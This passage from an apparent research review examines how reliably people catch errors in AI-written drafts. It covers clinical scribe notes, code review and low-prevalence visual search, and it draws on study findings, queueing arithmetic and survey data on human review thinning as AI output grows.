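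Human review also does well in some visual tasks. A Swedish trial in Sánchez's review randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each image, or to screening with AI support. Screening with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, and involved 44% less reading work. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when its output points to a place in an image, because a radiologist can quickly inspect that place. Checking a proposed diagnosis, by contrast, takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but it would also account for the transcriptionists' success, since they could check each doubtful phrase against a few seconds of audio.

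### How far the catch rates depend on planted defects

The catch rates in the table, except those for dictated notes, depend heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Biro and colleagues used only four defective drafts, and a different four could have given quite a different average. In the coding experiment, participants fixed 75% of the silent defects in the refund task but only 8% in another task.

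The samples are also small. The 39% catch rate has a 95% interval of roughly 29% to 51% if we treat the 71 silent defects as independent. The true uncertainty is larger, because nearly every participant contributed two of the 71 results and all the defects came from six tasks.

It isn't clear whether people do better in an experiment or at work. One participant in the coding study admitted trying less hard because the tasks felt low-stakes. But participants may also expect tricks and have fewer interruptions than a doctor between appointments. The experiments also presented defects far more often than many current systems would, and reviewers may behave differently when defects are rare.

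The coding figure also covers only defects that the tests missed, because participants couldn't submit their code until it passed the supplied tests. A team's overall catch rate would be higher if its tests found many of the defects before human review.

Zhou and colleagues avoided most of these problems by studying natural errors in real patients' notes. But their result may not apply to language models. Speech recognition often produces obvious nonsense, such as "cereal" for "serial", whereas a language model's mistakes tend to come in fluent sentences. Careful readers also missed errors. When two people independently marked errors in a subset of the notes for the study, each missed about 22% of the errors the other marked.

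### Are omissions harder to catch?

O'Kane and colleagues conclude from simulation studies that omissions in AI-written notes may be particularly hard to spot, because nothing in the note shows that something is missing. Omissions were also more common than invented content in the studies they review. AI scribes left out 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts, while 1.47% of the sentences in the notes were hallucinated.

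Reviewers judged 44% of the inventions serious enough that they could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. Multiplying each frequency by its share of serious cases gives 0.65% for inventions and 0.58% for omissions. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because one is a percentage of sentences in the notes and the other is a percentage of sentences in the transcripts. But they don't justify checking only for inventions, even though those are easier to look for.

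The direct evidence that people miss omissions more often than other errors is weaker than the argument for it. In the notes that Zhou and colleagues studied, missing words made up 35% of the errors in the software's text and 41% of those left after signing. The number of missing-word errors left after signing was 4.7% of the original number, compared with 3.7% for all other errors, a small difference. These omissions were also mostly gaps within a sentence, which are easier to notice than the absence of a whole topic. In the experiment by Biro and colleagues, most physicians also missed the misspelled medication and the outdated vaccine advice, which were both visible in the text.

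Reports from users are also limited, because users can report only the errors they notice. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians wrote 147 comments on AI summaries of patients' records, and they mentioned missing information more often than invented information. The summaries probably left out more than the physicians reported.

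Reviewers can look for omissions more easily if they know what a model tends to leave out. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* found that scribes most often dropped psychosocial details (such as a patient's worries or social history), normal findings, and symptoms the patient had reported. A doctor can check a draft for these items while the conversation with the patient is fresh. AI reviewers have trouble with omissions too. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers, and the seven that no system caught were all omissions.

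In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 73 people who delegate work to agents rated different kinds of failure and considered the more severe ones harder to notice. People who had experienced a failure before found it easier to notice. These ratings are opinions, not measured catch rates, but if they are right, a reviewer who catches half of all defects may prevent less than half of the harm.

### How often people check at all

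In experiments, researchers give people a draft and ask them to respond to it, but people at work and at home can accept a draft without checking it. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, including only 13% who said they always did, and 24% said they checked rarely or never.

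Some people didn't check because the task was unimportant, which is often sensible. Others trusted the tool after using it for a while, or felt that checking defeated the purpose of using it to save time. A quarter of those who answered said they compared results with other sources. About 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues warn that this habit could let subtle errors through.

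Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI and found similar habits. One person checked the output at first but stopped after it had proved reliable. Another looked closely at an agent's work only when something had gone wrong, and so would miss any defect that caused no obvious problem.

Professionals report checking more, but their habits vary widely. *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) surveyed British general practitioners in August 2025, including 141 who used AI scribes. Of these users, about 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the notes, 41% said they corrected nearly all their notes, and 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer. Fox and colleagues found errors in 31% of scribes' notes, so doctors who correct so few are probably leaving some errors in place, unless their scribe is unusually accurate or they see simpler cases.

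Checking every note would take up a large part of a clinician's day. In simulations cited by O'Kane and colleagues, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft. About two thirds of the scribe users in the British survey saw at least 26 patients a day. At that speed, editing 26 drafts would take nearly two hours.

Both surveys rely on self-reports, and people probably overstate how carefully they check. The American survey also counts people rather than drafts, and someone who "sometimes" checks may check one answer in two or one in twenty.

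The overall catch rate is the share of drafts checked multiplied by the catch rate of those checks, provided that people don't choose the worse drafts to check. If the online shop's developer checks three in four exports and catches half of the bad ones among them, the overall catch rate is 37.5%. At a 30% error rate, about 19% of all exports then go out with a defect. Checking every export equally well would reduce this to 15%. Still checking three in four but catching three quarters of the bad ones among them would reduce it to about 13%.

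## Do people check worse when errors are rare, and what helps?

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. The catch rates in the previous section come mostly from experiments with frequent defects, so they may be too high for a model that is wrong only 2% of the time. Even so, fewer defects usually reach the user, because a better model makes far fewer of them.

### Why rare errors are easy to miss

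The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in "Ironies of automation" (1983). As Naito (2026) summarises it in *Flow-by-Flow*, automation leaves people to watch a system that usually works and step in when it fails in an unfamiliar way, which is the work that suits them least. If the online shop's developer lets a model write all the payment code, the developer's remaining job is to spot the occasional bad function, with less and less recent practice at writing good ones.

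Attention also tends to fade during long periods of monitoring. Psychologists who study this decline in vigilance usually have people wait for a brief signal, such as an odd tone, that they can't go back to if they miss it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a medical image stays in view until the person moves on. A draft does too, so the vigilance results may not carry over directly.

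Experiments on visual search are a closer match. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people screen artificial images of baggage. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. In later experiments on this "low-prevalence effect", miss rates rose from about 10% to 30–40%, as Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*.

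Specialists also miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into an urban hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a study where half the cases were cancers. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the study, according to HealthManagement's *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, because a research session also has fewer interruptions than a clinic.

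The frequency of each kind of error matters, as well as the overall error rate. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. So a reviewer who regularly catches null values could still miss a kind of defect that turns up once a year.

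Repeated success can also make people complacent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how automation bias leads people to overlook problems that a system fails to flag and to act on its wrong advice. The size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether anyone holds the person accountable. An occasional visible failure may not keep people alert. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, programmers took more care after a failure, but the effect seemed to wear off within a task or so.

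People also tend to believe text that is easy to read, and models write fluently whether or not they are right. Labelling the text as AI-generated doesn't solve this, because in experiments Naito cites, such labels made people rate the same content as less accurate regardless of whether it was true.

### Lapses of attention and reasonable economies

People can catch fewer errors without having become careless. Psychologists distinguish sensitivity (how well someone can tell a defective item from a sound one) from criterion (how much evidence they need before calling an item defective). Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets were rare, the criterion shifted by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, with no reliable change in sensitivity. The true shift is probably smaller, because small studies reported the most extreme results.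 The analysis also covers fewer than half of the comparisons that qualified, because many publications lacked the necessary data.

Asking for more evidence before sending a draft back makes sense when defects are rare. Suppose an odd-looking line appears in 80% of the shop's defective drafts and 10% of its sound ones. A draft with such a line has a 77% chance of being defective at a 30% error rate but only a 14% chance at a 2% error rate, so the developer has much less reason to send it back. Checking for less time can make sense too, since the best catch rate in Lijo's example is only about 58% when 2% of drafts are wrong.

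In a lapse, by contrast, the person means to look properly but doesn't. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls 1,420 times. The T was present in 10% of the searches for some participants and in 50% for the others. After a quarter of the searches, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the search or something else.

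People missed more targets when their minds had wandered. In most of the statistical models that accounted for this, the rarity of the target explained little more. Dewis and colleagues conclude that mind wandering explains much of the low-prevalence effect, but probably not all.

That conclusion depends on honest and accurate self-reports. The group with rare targets reported clearly more mind wandering only after searches that contained a T. Finding the T may have made people feel they had been concentrating, in which case some of the reported wandering would be a result of missing the target and not its cause.

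Response times give some evidence about whether people are choosing to search less or their minds are wandering. People generally decide faster that nothing is there when targets are rare, which fits with choosing to search less. But in the searches without a T, they were slower when their minds had wandered. A developer who spends ten minutes on a draft and misses the defect may have been thinking about something else, so the time a reviewer logs is weak evidence of how well they checked.

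If people are economising, changing the rewards should change what they do. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people located rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets were rewarded more than common ones. But rarity still affected performance more than the reward did.

### Does better AI make people less careful?

Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that a more accurate AI can lead to worse decisions because people put in less effort. In the paper's mathematical model, a person can either follow a machine's advice or work out the right answer. A correct decision is worth 1 and the effort of working it out subtracts C, so the person does the work only if the chance that the machine is wrong is greater than C.

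Suppose C is 0.2. If the machine's advice has a 75% chance of being right, the person does the work and is always right. If the chance is 85%, the person follows the advice, so accuracy falls from 100% to 85% even though the machine has improved. But the person is better off, because the average payoff is 0.85, compared with 0.80 for doing the work once the effort is subtracted. In this model, "falling asleep" is a reasonable way to save effort. It becomes a problem when an employer or a customer bears the consequences of the mistakes.

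Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters. Each had an hour to review 44 applications for a software job and decide whom to interview, based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so Dell'Acqua could score every decision. Each recruiter received either no advice or advice from an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or always. The instructions stated how accurate the AI was, and the recruiters practised with feedback before the 32 applications that counted.

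Recruiters with the 75% AI spent longer on each application than those with the 85% AI and followed its advice less often. They were also more accurate on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. The difference in accuracy was too small to be statistically reliable when only the decision to interview or not was scored. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the benefit of the weaker AI. Recruiters worked faster in the second half of the main task, but their accuracy hardly changed, so there was no sign of declining vigilance within the hour.

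Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, estimates from the experiment's published results that recruiters made the right decision 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one. These estimates contradict Ethan Mollick's popular account of the experiment in his book *Co-Intelligence*, in which recruiters with the better AI did worse than those without AI.

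They also suggest that the recruiters' main mistake was rejecting correct advice, not inattention. Accepting all of the better AI's advice would have made them right 85% of the time. The recruiters were right 74.4% of the time, so they must have rejected correct advice on at least a tenth of the applications. Collins concludes that a company should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

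Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, though the differences in time and effort seem more likely to. Besides giving different accuracy figures, the instructions said that the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". This wording might have affected the recruiters more than the numbers did.

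People can make a good AI's results worse without being lazy. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person and an AI whose judgments are based on partly the same information. If the person treats the AI's advice as an independent second opinion, they count the shared evidence twice. Once the AI is good enough, it does better alone than with such a person's help. If most of the information is shared, this happens as soon as the AI becomes more accurate than the person. In the model, someone who weighed the evidence correctly would always add something, however good the AI was.

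The recruiters fit this pattern, but their task differs from checking a draft. Nothing in an application could settle how well the applicant had scored in maths, so recruiters who overruled the AI were guessing. The shop's developer, by contrast, can run the export and see whether the addresses come out garbled. The experiment is a reason not to let people overrule a good model on a hunch, but it doesn't show that running the model's code is a waste of time. It also doesn't justify choosing a weaker model to keep people alert, as Dell'Acqua suggests a company might, because the gain in correct decisions was about one percentage point at best.

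### When fewer defects escape anyway

The engineering firm Walter P Moore tested a model on the professional engineering exam, and it scored about 70%, roughly what a graduate engineer might. Dan Reynolds, who leads the firm's AI work, told the American Society of Civil Engineers that a model that was right 98% of the time still couldn't control a whole design by itself, and that the remaining 2% of mistakes would be "that much harder to identify and correct".

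The evidence on rare targets supports Reynolds about the catch rate. The number of defects that get through also depends on how many there were:

escaped defects = number of drafts × q × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose the shop's model improves from a 30% error rate to 2%, and the developer's catch rate falls from 50% to 20%. The number of defective drafts reaching customers still falls, from 15 in 100 to 1.6. But reviewing becomes very dull, because the developer finds a defect in only one draft in 250, down from about one in seven.

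The table shows the result for other catch rates. The fall from 92% to 27% comes from the baggage game, and the fall from 97% to 58% is the best response in Lijo's example.

| Catch rate at q = 30% | Catch rate at q = 2% | Escaped defects per 100 drafts before | Escaped defects per 100 drafts after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 15 | 1.6 |
| 92% | 27% | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 97% | 58% | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 97% | 27% | 0.9 | 1.5 |

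The error rate has fallen to a fifteenth of its earlier level, so more defects escape than before only if the share that the developer misses grows more than fifteenfold. That share grew about fourfold in Wolfe's baggage experiment and ninefold in the game. Because it can't exceed 100%, it can grow more than fifteenfold only if the developer used to miss less than 6.7% of the defects. None of the reviewers in the previous section's table came close to missing so few.

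Worse checking when errors are rare can therefore cancel out a model's improvement only where the checking used to be excellent, as it may be in structural engineering. Even there, the new defects would have to be very hard to find. At worst, the developer finds none of them, and two drafts in 100 go out with a defect.

Total harm could still rise if the surviving defects were much worse than the old ones. In the first row of the table, each would have to do more than nine times as much damage. This is plausible if the model has stopped making typing errors but still occasionally miscalculates the load on a beam. The calculation also holds only if the number of drafts stays the same.

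### Arguments on both sides instead of a recommendation

One way to help reviewers is to change how the AI presents its answer. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts on a simulated social network and choose the law that each post broke. For some, the AI highlighted one law and gave a reason. For others, it listed arguments for and against several laws and highlighted none. A control group worked without AI. Everyone who had AI help received good advice on one illegal post and bad advice on another.

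When the AI was wrong, 74% of people who saw both sides chose the right law, compared with 46% of those who saw a recommendation. This is a large improvement, especially as the arguments for the wrong law were stronger. The benefit was greatest when the AI's mistake was plausible, and smaller when the suggested law had nothing to do with the post.

When the AI was right, people who saw both sides did slightly worse, at 82% compared with 86.7%, although the difference could be due to chance. They also took longer, with a median of 236 seconds compared with 204. Seeing both sides didn't improve the reasons people wrote for their reports.

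Whether the two-sided display is better overall depends on the error rate. If the AI were wrong 30% of the time, people would be correct about 80% of the time with the two-sided display and 74% with the recommendation. If it were wrong 2% of the time, the figures would be 82% and 86%. The two displays would perform equally well at an error rate of about 14%. These estimates assume that the small difference on correct advice is real and that people would behave the same way if errors were less common than in the experiment.

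The experiment also can't show why the display worked. The arguments may have made people think, or people may have done better because no answer was highlighted in advance. If the highlighting was the problem, a designer could remove it without adding text for people to read.

### Explanations and deciding first

Explanations help less reliably. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which they sometimes made people rely on AI too much, but helped when checking the AI's answer was easier than doing the task alone. An explanation that points to the line in a supplier's price list gives the developer something to check, while a confident paragraph about how the import works may only make the code more convincing.

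The same summary reports that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide for themselves before they see it. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function. It suits short decisions, such as which of two diagnoses is more likely. But if a program takes an hour to write, writing it yourself before seeing the AI's draft would use up all the time the draft was meant to save.

A developer could borrow part of the idea by writing down a few expected results before opening the draft. For example, someone who has noted that a charge and an equal refund should cancel out is less likely to overlook the refund bug from the previous section. This adaptation may not work as well as making the whole decision first.

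### Planting errors on purpose

Another approach is to make errors less rare by planting some. Many countries require airport scanners to insert images of weapons into scans of real bags and to show a message afterwards saying the weapon was fake. Airports use this mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance, but it might also help them find real weapons.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) mixed extra searches that always contained a target into a letter-search task, and showed participants afterwards where the target was. In an experiment with 32 students, who looked for a T or an O, detection of targets in the ordinary searches rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. False alarms didn't increase significantly.

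The students didn't inspect more letters after the change. Eye tracking showed that they looked first at letters resembling the target planted most often. In another experiment, planting only one of the two targets didn't improve detection of the other. A team that plants only null-value bugs should therefore not expect its reviewers to find more rounding errors.

Planting errors also takes a lot of time when real ones are rare. The students did one planted search for every three real ones. At that ratio, the shop's developer would review 33 planted drafts with every 100 real ones, two of them defective. If the catch rate rose by the same 7.6 percentage points, the developer would catch about 0.15 more real defects. The developer would therefore review roughly 220 planted drafts for each extra defect caught, which would take 18 hours at five minutes a draft. An escaped price error takes up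 ten hours in Lijo's example, so the shop would lose time.

The gain might be larger in code review than in a letter search, or there might be none. In work with higher stakes, 18 hours could be well worth spending. A team can also use planted errors to measure its catch rate, which takes far fewer of them. The team must remove them all before anyone uses the work.

Other studies of planted targets are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases was no better than having two people read each image.

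### Feedback, highlighting and forced delays

Feedback by itself doesn't help. In the studies Caruso and colleagues pooled, telling people after every item whether they had been right made the low-prevalence effect larger. When almost every item is sound, nearly all the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people come to expect nothing. Planted errors seem to work because they lead people to expect more errors. Becker and colleagues' last experiment suggests that how often targets seem to appear matters more than the feedback.

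Withholding feedback also risks false alarms. In some experiments, people who sorted items into categories without learning the right answers began to count borderline cases as members of a category that had become rare. A reviewer who hasn't seen a real defect for weeks may similarly start sending back harmless drafts.

Tools could highlight the parts of a draft that the model is least sure about. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists communicating uncertainty among the things that effective oversight may require, but this is a proposal, not a measured improvement in catch rates. Highlighting would probably help people catch the errors it marks, but it would leave the model's confident errors unmarked, and people could miss more of those. The British breast-screening readers in the previous section found fewer of the cancers that the AI had failed to mark than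 they did without its prompts.

Several attempts to make people search more thoroughly have failed. Becker and colleagues list earlier studies in which neither a forced delay before answering nor splitting the image into two halves eliminated the low-prevalence effect. An eye tracker that showed people which areas they hadn't looked at didn't even make their searches more thorough. Filming people improved their detection overall, but they still missed more targets when targets were rare. Requiring every reviewer to keep a draft open for at least five minutes probably wouldn't catch many more defects.

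## What happens when drafts arrive faster than people can review them?

Most ways to help reviewers catch more defects take extra time per draft. That time is becoming scarcer because AI has sped up writing code much more than reviewing it. If the number of drafts doubles and reviewers' hours stay the same, drafts wait longer, reviewers spend less time on each one, or some drafts go out without review.

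Suppose the online shop's reviewers can spend 20 hours a week on pull requests. At first 40 arrive each week, and each gets a 30-minute review. Then the developers start using agents, and 80 arrive each week. Suppose also that 30% of the pull requests are defective and that κ, the average time to find a defect, is 20 minutes. By the search formula from Lijo's model, a 30-minute review catches 78% of the defects and a 15-minute review catches 53%.

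| Situation | Reviews per week | Minutes per review | Growth of backlog per week | Defective pull requests merged per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 40 | 30 | none | 2.7 |
| Let the extra work wait | 40 | 30 | 40 | 2.7 |
| Halve the review time | 80 | 15 | none | 11.3 |
| Merge half without review | 40 | 30 | none | 14.7 |

If the team lets the extra work wait, a new pull request will wait four weeks for review after a month. If it halves the time spent on each review, about four times as many defects get through, because there are twice as many defective drafts and reviewers miss a larger share of them. The error rate would have to fall from 30% to about 7% to make up for this. Merging half the work without review is worse, because reviewers find the most defects in the first few minutes. But it could be the better choice if the team knew which pull requests were safe.

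The example assumes that work arrives steadily. When it arrives at random, waits get longer well before reviewers run out of hours. In the simplest model of a queue, if one reviewer is busy for a share ρ of the time, the average wait is ρ/(1 − ρ) times the average length of a review. If reviews average 30 minutes, the average wait is 30 minutes when the reviewer is busy half the time and four and a half hours when the reviewer is busy 90% of the time.

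### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed record of drafts outpacing review comes from a mid-sized business software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged per month within twelve months. The company paid for coding tools without usage limits. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

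The company reached its target after ten months. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Little changed when the officer announced the target. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing as they used it more. Some of the doubling may have had other causes, and a stricter comparison with colleagues in the same months puts the gain at 1.46 times. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

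By the end, AI was writing about 90% of the pull requests. The total number of pull requests had risen 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so the average load per reviewer had roughly doubled.

The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell first, from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. Automated review overtook human review within months of the announcement. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 a year later, so the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

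The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. Reviewers handled most of the extra work this way. An approval without comment doesn't prove that nobody read the code, and about half of all pull requests already received one before the target.

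Waiting times peaked in 2025, when the slowest tenth of pull requests took more than about 66 hours from first commit to merge. This figure fell in early 2026, but only because the company had begun letting more changes skip human review. Among pull requests that a person commented on, the slowest tenth took more than 63 hours before the rise in volume, 114 at the peak, and 73 in 2026.

### What stable revert rates can miss

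The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. It should have risen if the missing reviews had been stopping many serious defects. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was also no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, according to He and colleagues.

This is the best reason not to be alarmed by the fall in human review. Tests and AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or the company may have skipped review mainly for safe changes. The earlier reviews may also not have been catching much. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

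However, the measures have large gaps. Developers revert a change only after someone notices a problem, so reverts don't capture unnoticed defects. Developers may also repair a bad change instead of reverting it, and the check on later fixes covers only those the original author makes within two weeks. If a colleague fixes the shop's refund code three months later, neither measure records a failure.

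The number of failures can also grow while the rate stays stable. At the April 2026 level of AI use, reverts per developer were an estimated 1.4 times as high as they would have been without AI, pull requests overall 1.8 times, and bug fixes 2.6 times. Without the company's issue tracker, He and colleagues couldn't tell whether developers were fixing old faults or new ones. They also had no records of service failures. An audit of merged changes, some with human review and some without, would be a more direct test.

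### Is human review getting thinner elsewhere?

Public code gives a more mixed picture than a single enthusiastic company does. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compared code review in early 2024 with the period from late 2025 to mid-2026. It covered open-source AI projects from 224 organisations, with between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter.

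Human comments per thousand lines of reviewed code fell by more than half between early 2024 and June 2026, to 36% of the earlier rate for pull requests with traces of AI use and 46% for the rest. The share of pull requests without such traces that received a human review stayed near 80%. Coverage held up much better than at the company, but reviews seem to have become less thorough.

Fewer comments per line doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers were working less. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code, and a reviewer who wrote the same number of comments on that much more code would leave about two-thirds fewer per line. AI also tends to write more lines for the same job, and automatic tools may now deal with small faults that people used to mention. The comparison between AI-written and other code is weaker still, because many developers leave no trace of using AI.

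In another set of public projects, human oversight of agents' work increased. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that over half of the agents' merged pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written pull requests. But in 40% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent to write it. Whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than human work depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer.

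Reviewers mostly say the job has become harder. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers at a large multinational software company and a survey of 2,590 in July and August 2026. The table shows how respondents compared their current work with their work before AI-assisted coding.

| Change reported | More than before | Less than before |
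|---|---|---|
| Difficulty keeping up with reviews | 56% | 22% |
| Reviews less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| Pull requests that were too large | 60% | 13% |
| Authors who couldn't explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| Code that was subtly wrong | 40% | 26% |
| Descriptions that left out needed context | 20% | 47% |

One interviewee said of rushed colleagues, "they want an approval, they don't want a review". But AI has also made some of a reviewer's work easier, since models write fuller descriptions than many developers did (see the last row of the table). Among respondents, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said it had improved their speed.

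Yet developers who used AI for reviewing reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, perhaps because those with the longest queues are the most likely to try it. The survey's response rate was only 9%, and people fed up with reviewing may have been more likely to respond.

### When outsiders send the drafts

Open-source projects accept pull requests from anyone, and the maintainers who decide what to merge are often volunteers. With generative AI, an outsider can now produce a plausible change in minutes and leave the maintainer to work out whether it is right. A company facing the same problem can at least ask its own developers to slow down.

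Rahman, Alam and colleagues (*Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 2026) surveyed 239 people with code review experience, many of them from open-source projects. About 78% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. Low-effort AI submissions from newcomers were a problem for 61%, but only 26% called them a major problem.

Most respondents didn't reject AI-written code outright. Before starting a review, 67% wanted the tests to pass and 57% wanted a clear description of the change's purpose. AI authorship made the biggest difference for refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does. If the tests passed, 52% would probably accept a person's refactoring without further explanation, but only 20% would accept an AI's. The true gap may be smaller, because respondents always answered the question about human work first and the two questions differed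 slightly.

The measured increase in work is modest on average. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) estimates that 294 projects received about 520 more pull requests a week than they would have without AI. That is fewer than two extra per project, although a busy project may receive far more. First-time contributors who never came back sent about 6% more pull requests than expected, and the share that maintainers merged was 18% lower. Together, these figures imply that maintainers reviewed more of these pull requests but merged roughly 13% fewer.

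Some projects have stopped rewarding submissions. In January 2026 cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended its programme of rewards for reporting security flaws. AI-written reports had taken up much of the maintainers' time and identified few real problems, according to *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026).

Xu and colleagues also studied projects that adopted GitHub's AI reviewer after its launch in February 2025. Reviews of people's pull requests became faster, but more pull requests arrived, so maintainers had more work at first. Submissions from people later declined, while those from automated accounts stayed high and took longer to review. Most of these accounts were older programs that follow fixed rules to do tasks such as updating a software library, so the result may not apply to agents. But it shows that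 adding review capacity can lead to more work for maintainers.

### More code than finished software

If reviewing and other human work limit how quickly software is finished, AI should increase the amount of code much more than the amount of finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found this pattern among more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

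| Measure of output | Level relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The commit figure includes agents that work alone, but the researchers didn't calculate those agents' effect on releases because they can't release software directly, as Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Without those agents, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than releases.

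Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra drafts are a poor replacement for human work. In a simple version with equal weights,

output = (½D⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where D is the supply of drafts and H is human effort, both set to 1 before AI. If drafts double and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. Even with an unlimited supply of drafts, it would rise by only 26%.

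The researchers chose the elasticity to fit the pattern in the table, so it isn't independent proof that people are the bottleneck. Review is only one of the human tasks between a pull request and a release, along with testing, polishing and deciding what customers want. A release may also contain more improvements than it used to, which a count of releases wouldn't show.

App store data can help show whether users benefited. More new apps have appeared since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied. Many of the new apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them.

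These results are compatible with the doubling at the company that He and colleagues studied. Merging a pull request is a middle stage of production, and the study had no data on what the company released or how much its customers used it.

### Do teams still understand their own code?

Reviewing also teaches developers what is in their product. One developer whom Newman and colleagues interviewed called it "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product". When an agent writes the code and a colleague approves it at a glance, there may be nobody who knows how it works. According to *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), researchers call this comprehension debt in an individual and cognitive debt in a team.

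The loss could make the queue worse. Someone who doesn't know the code takes longer to find a defect in the next change, so κ rises as the time available for each review falls.

Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who said "there are days where everything breaks and I don't understand why". Developers in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) knowingly accepted code they couldn't yet explain. When it failed, some handed the problem back to an agent and relied on tests to confirm the fix.

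Small experiments support the concern for individuals. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026), 35 students, academics and professional developers each wrote one short piece of code by hand and another with a chat model. The researchers then planted errors in both and asked each participant to find them. Participants searched the code they had written by hand 20% faster and found 11% more of the errors in it. Those who relied heavily on the model and engaged little with the task understood the code significantly less well.

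Writing with the model was significantly faster, which may justify some of the later loss. The participants also worked on one short function and searched it in the same session. After six months, developers may have forgotten the code they wrote by hand too, which would narrow the gap, but a system of a million lines could widen it.

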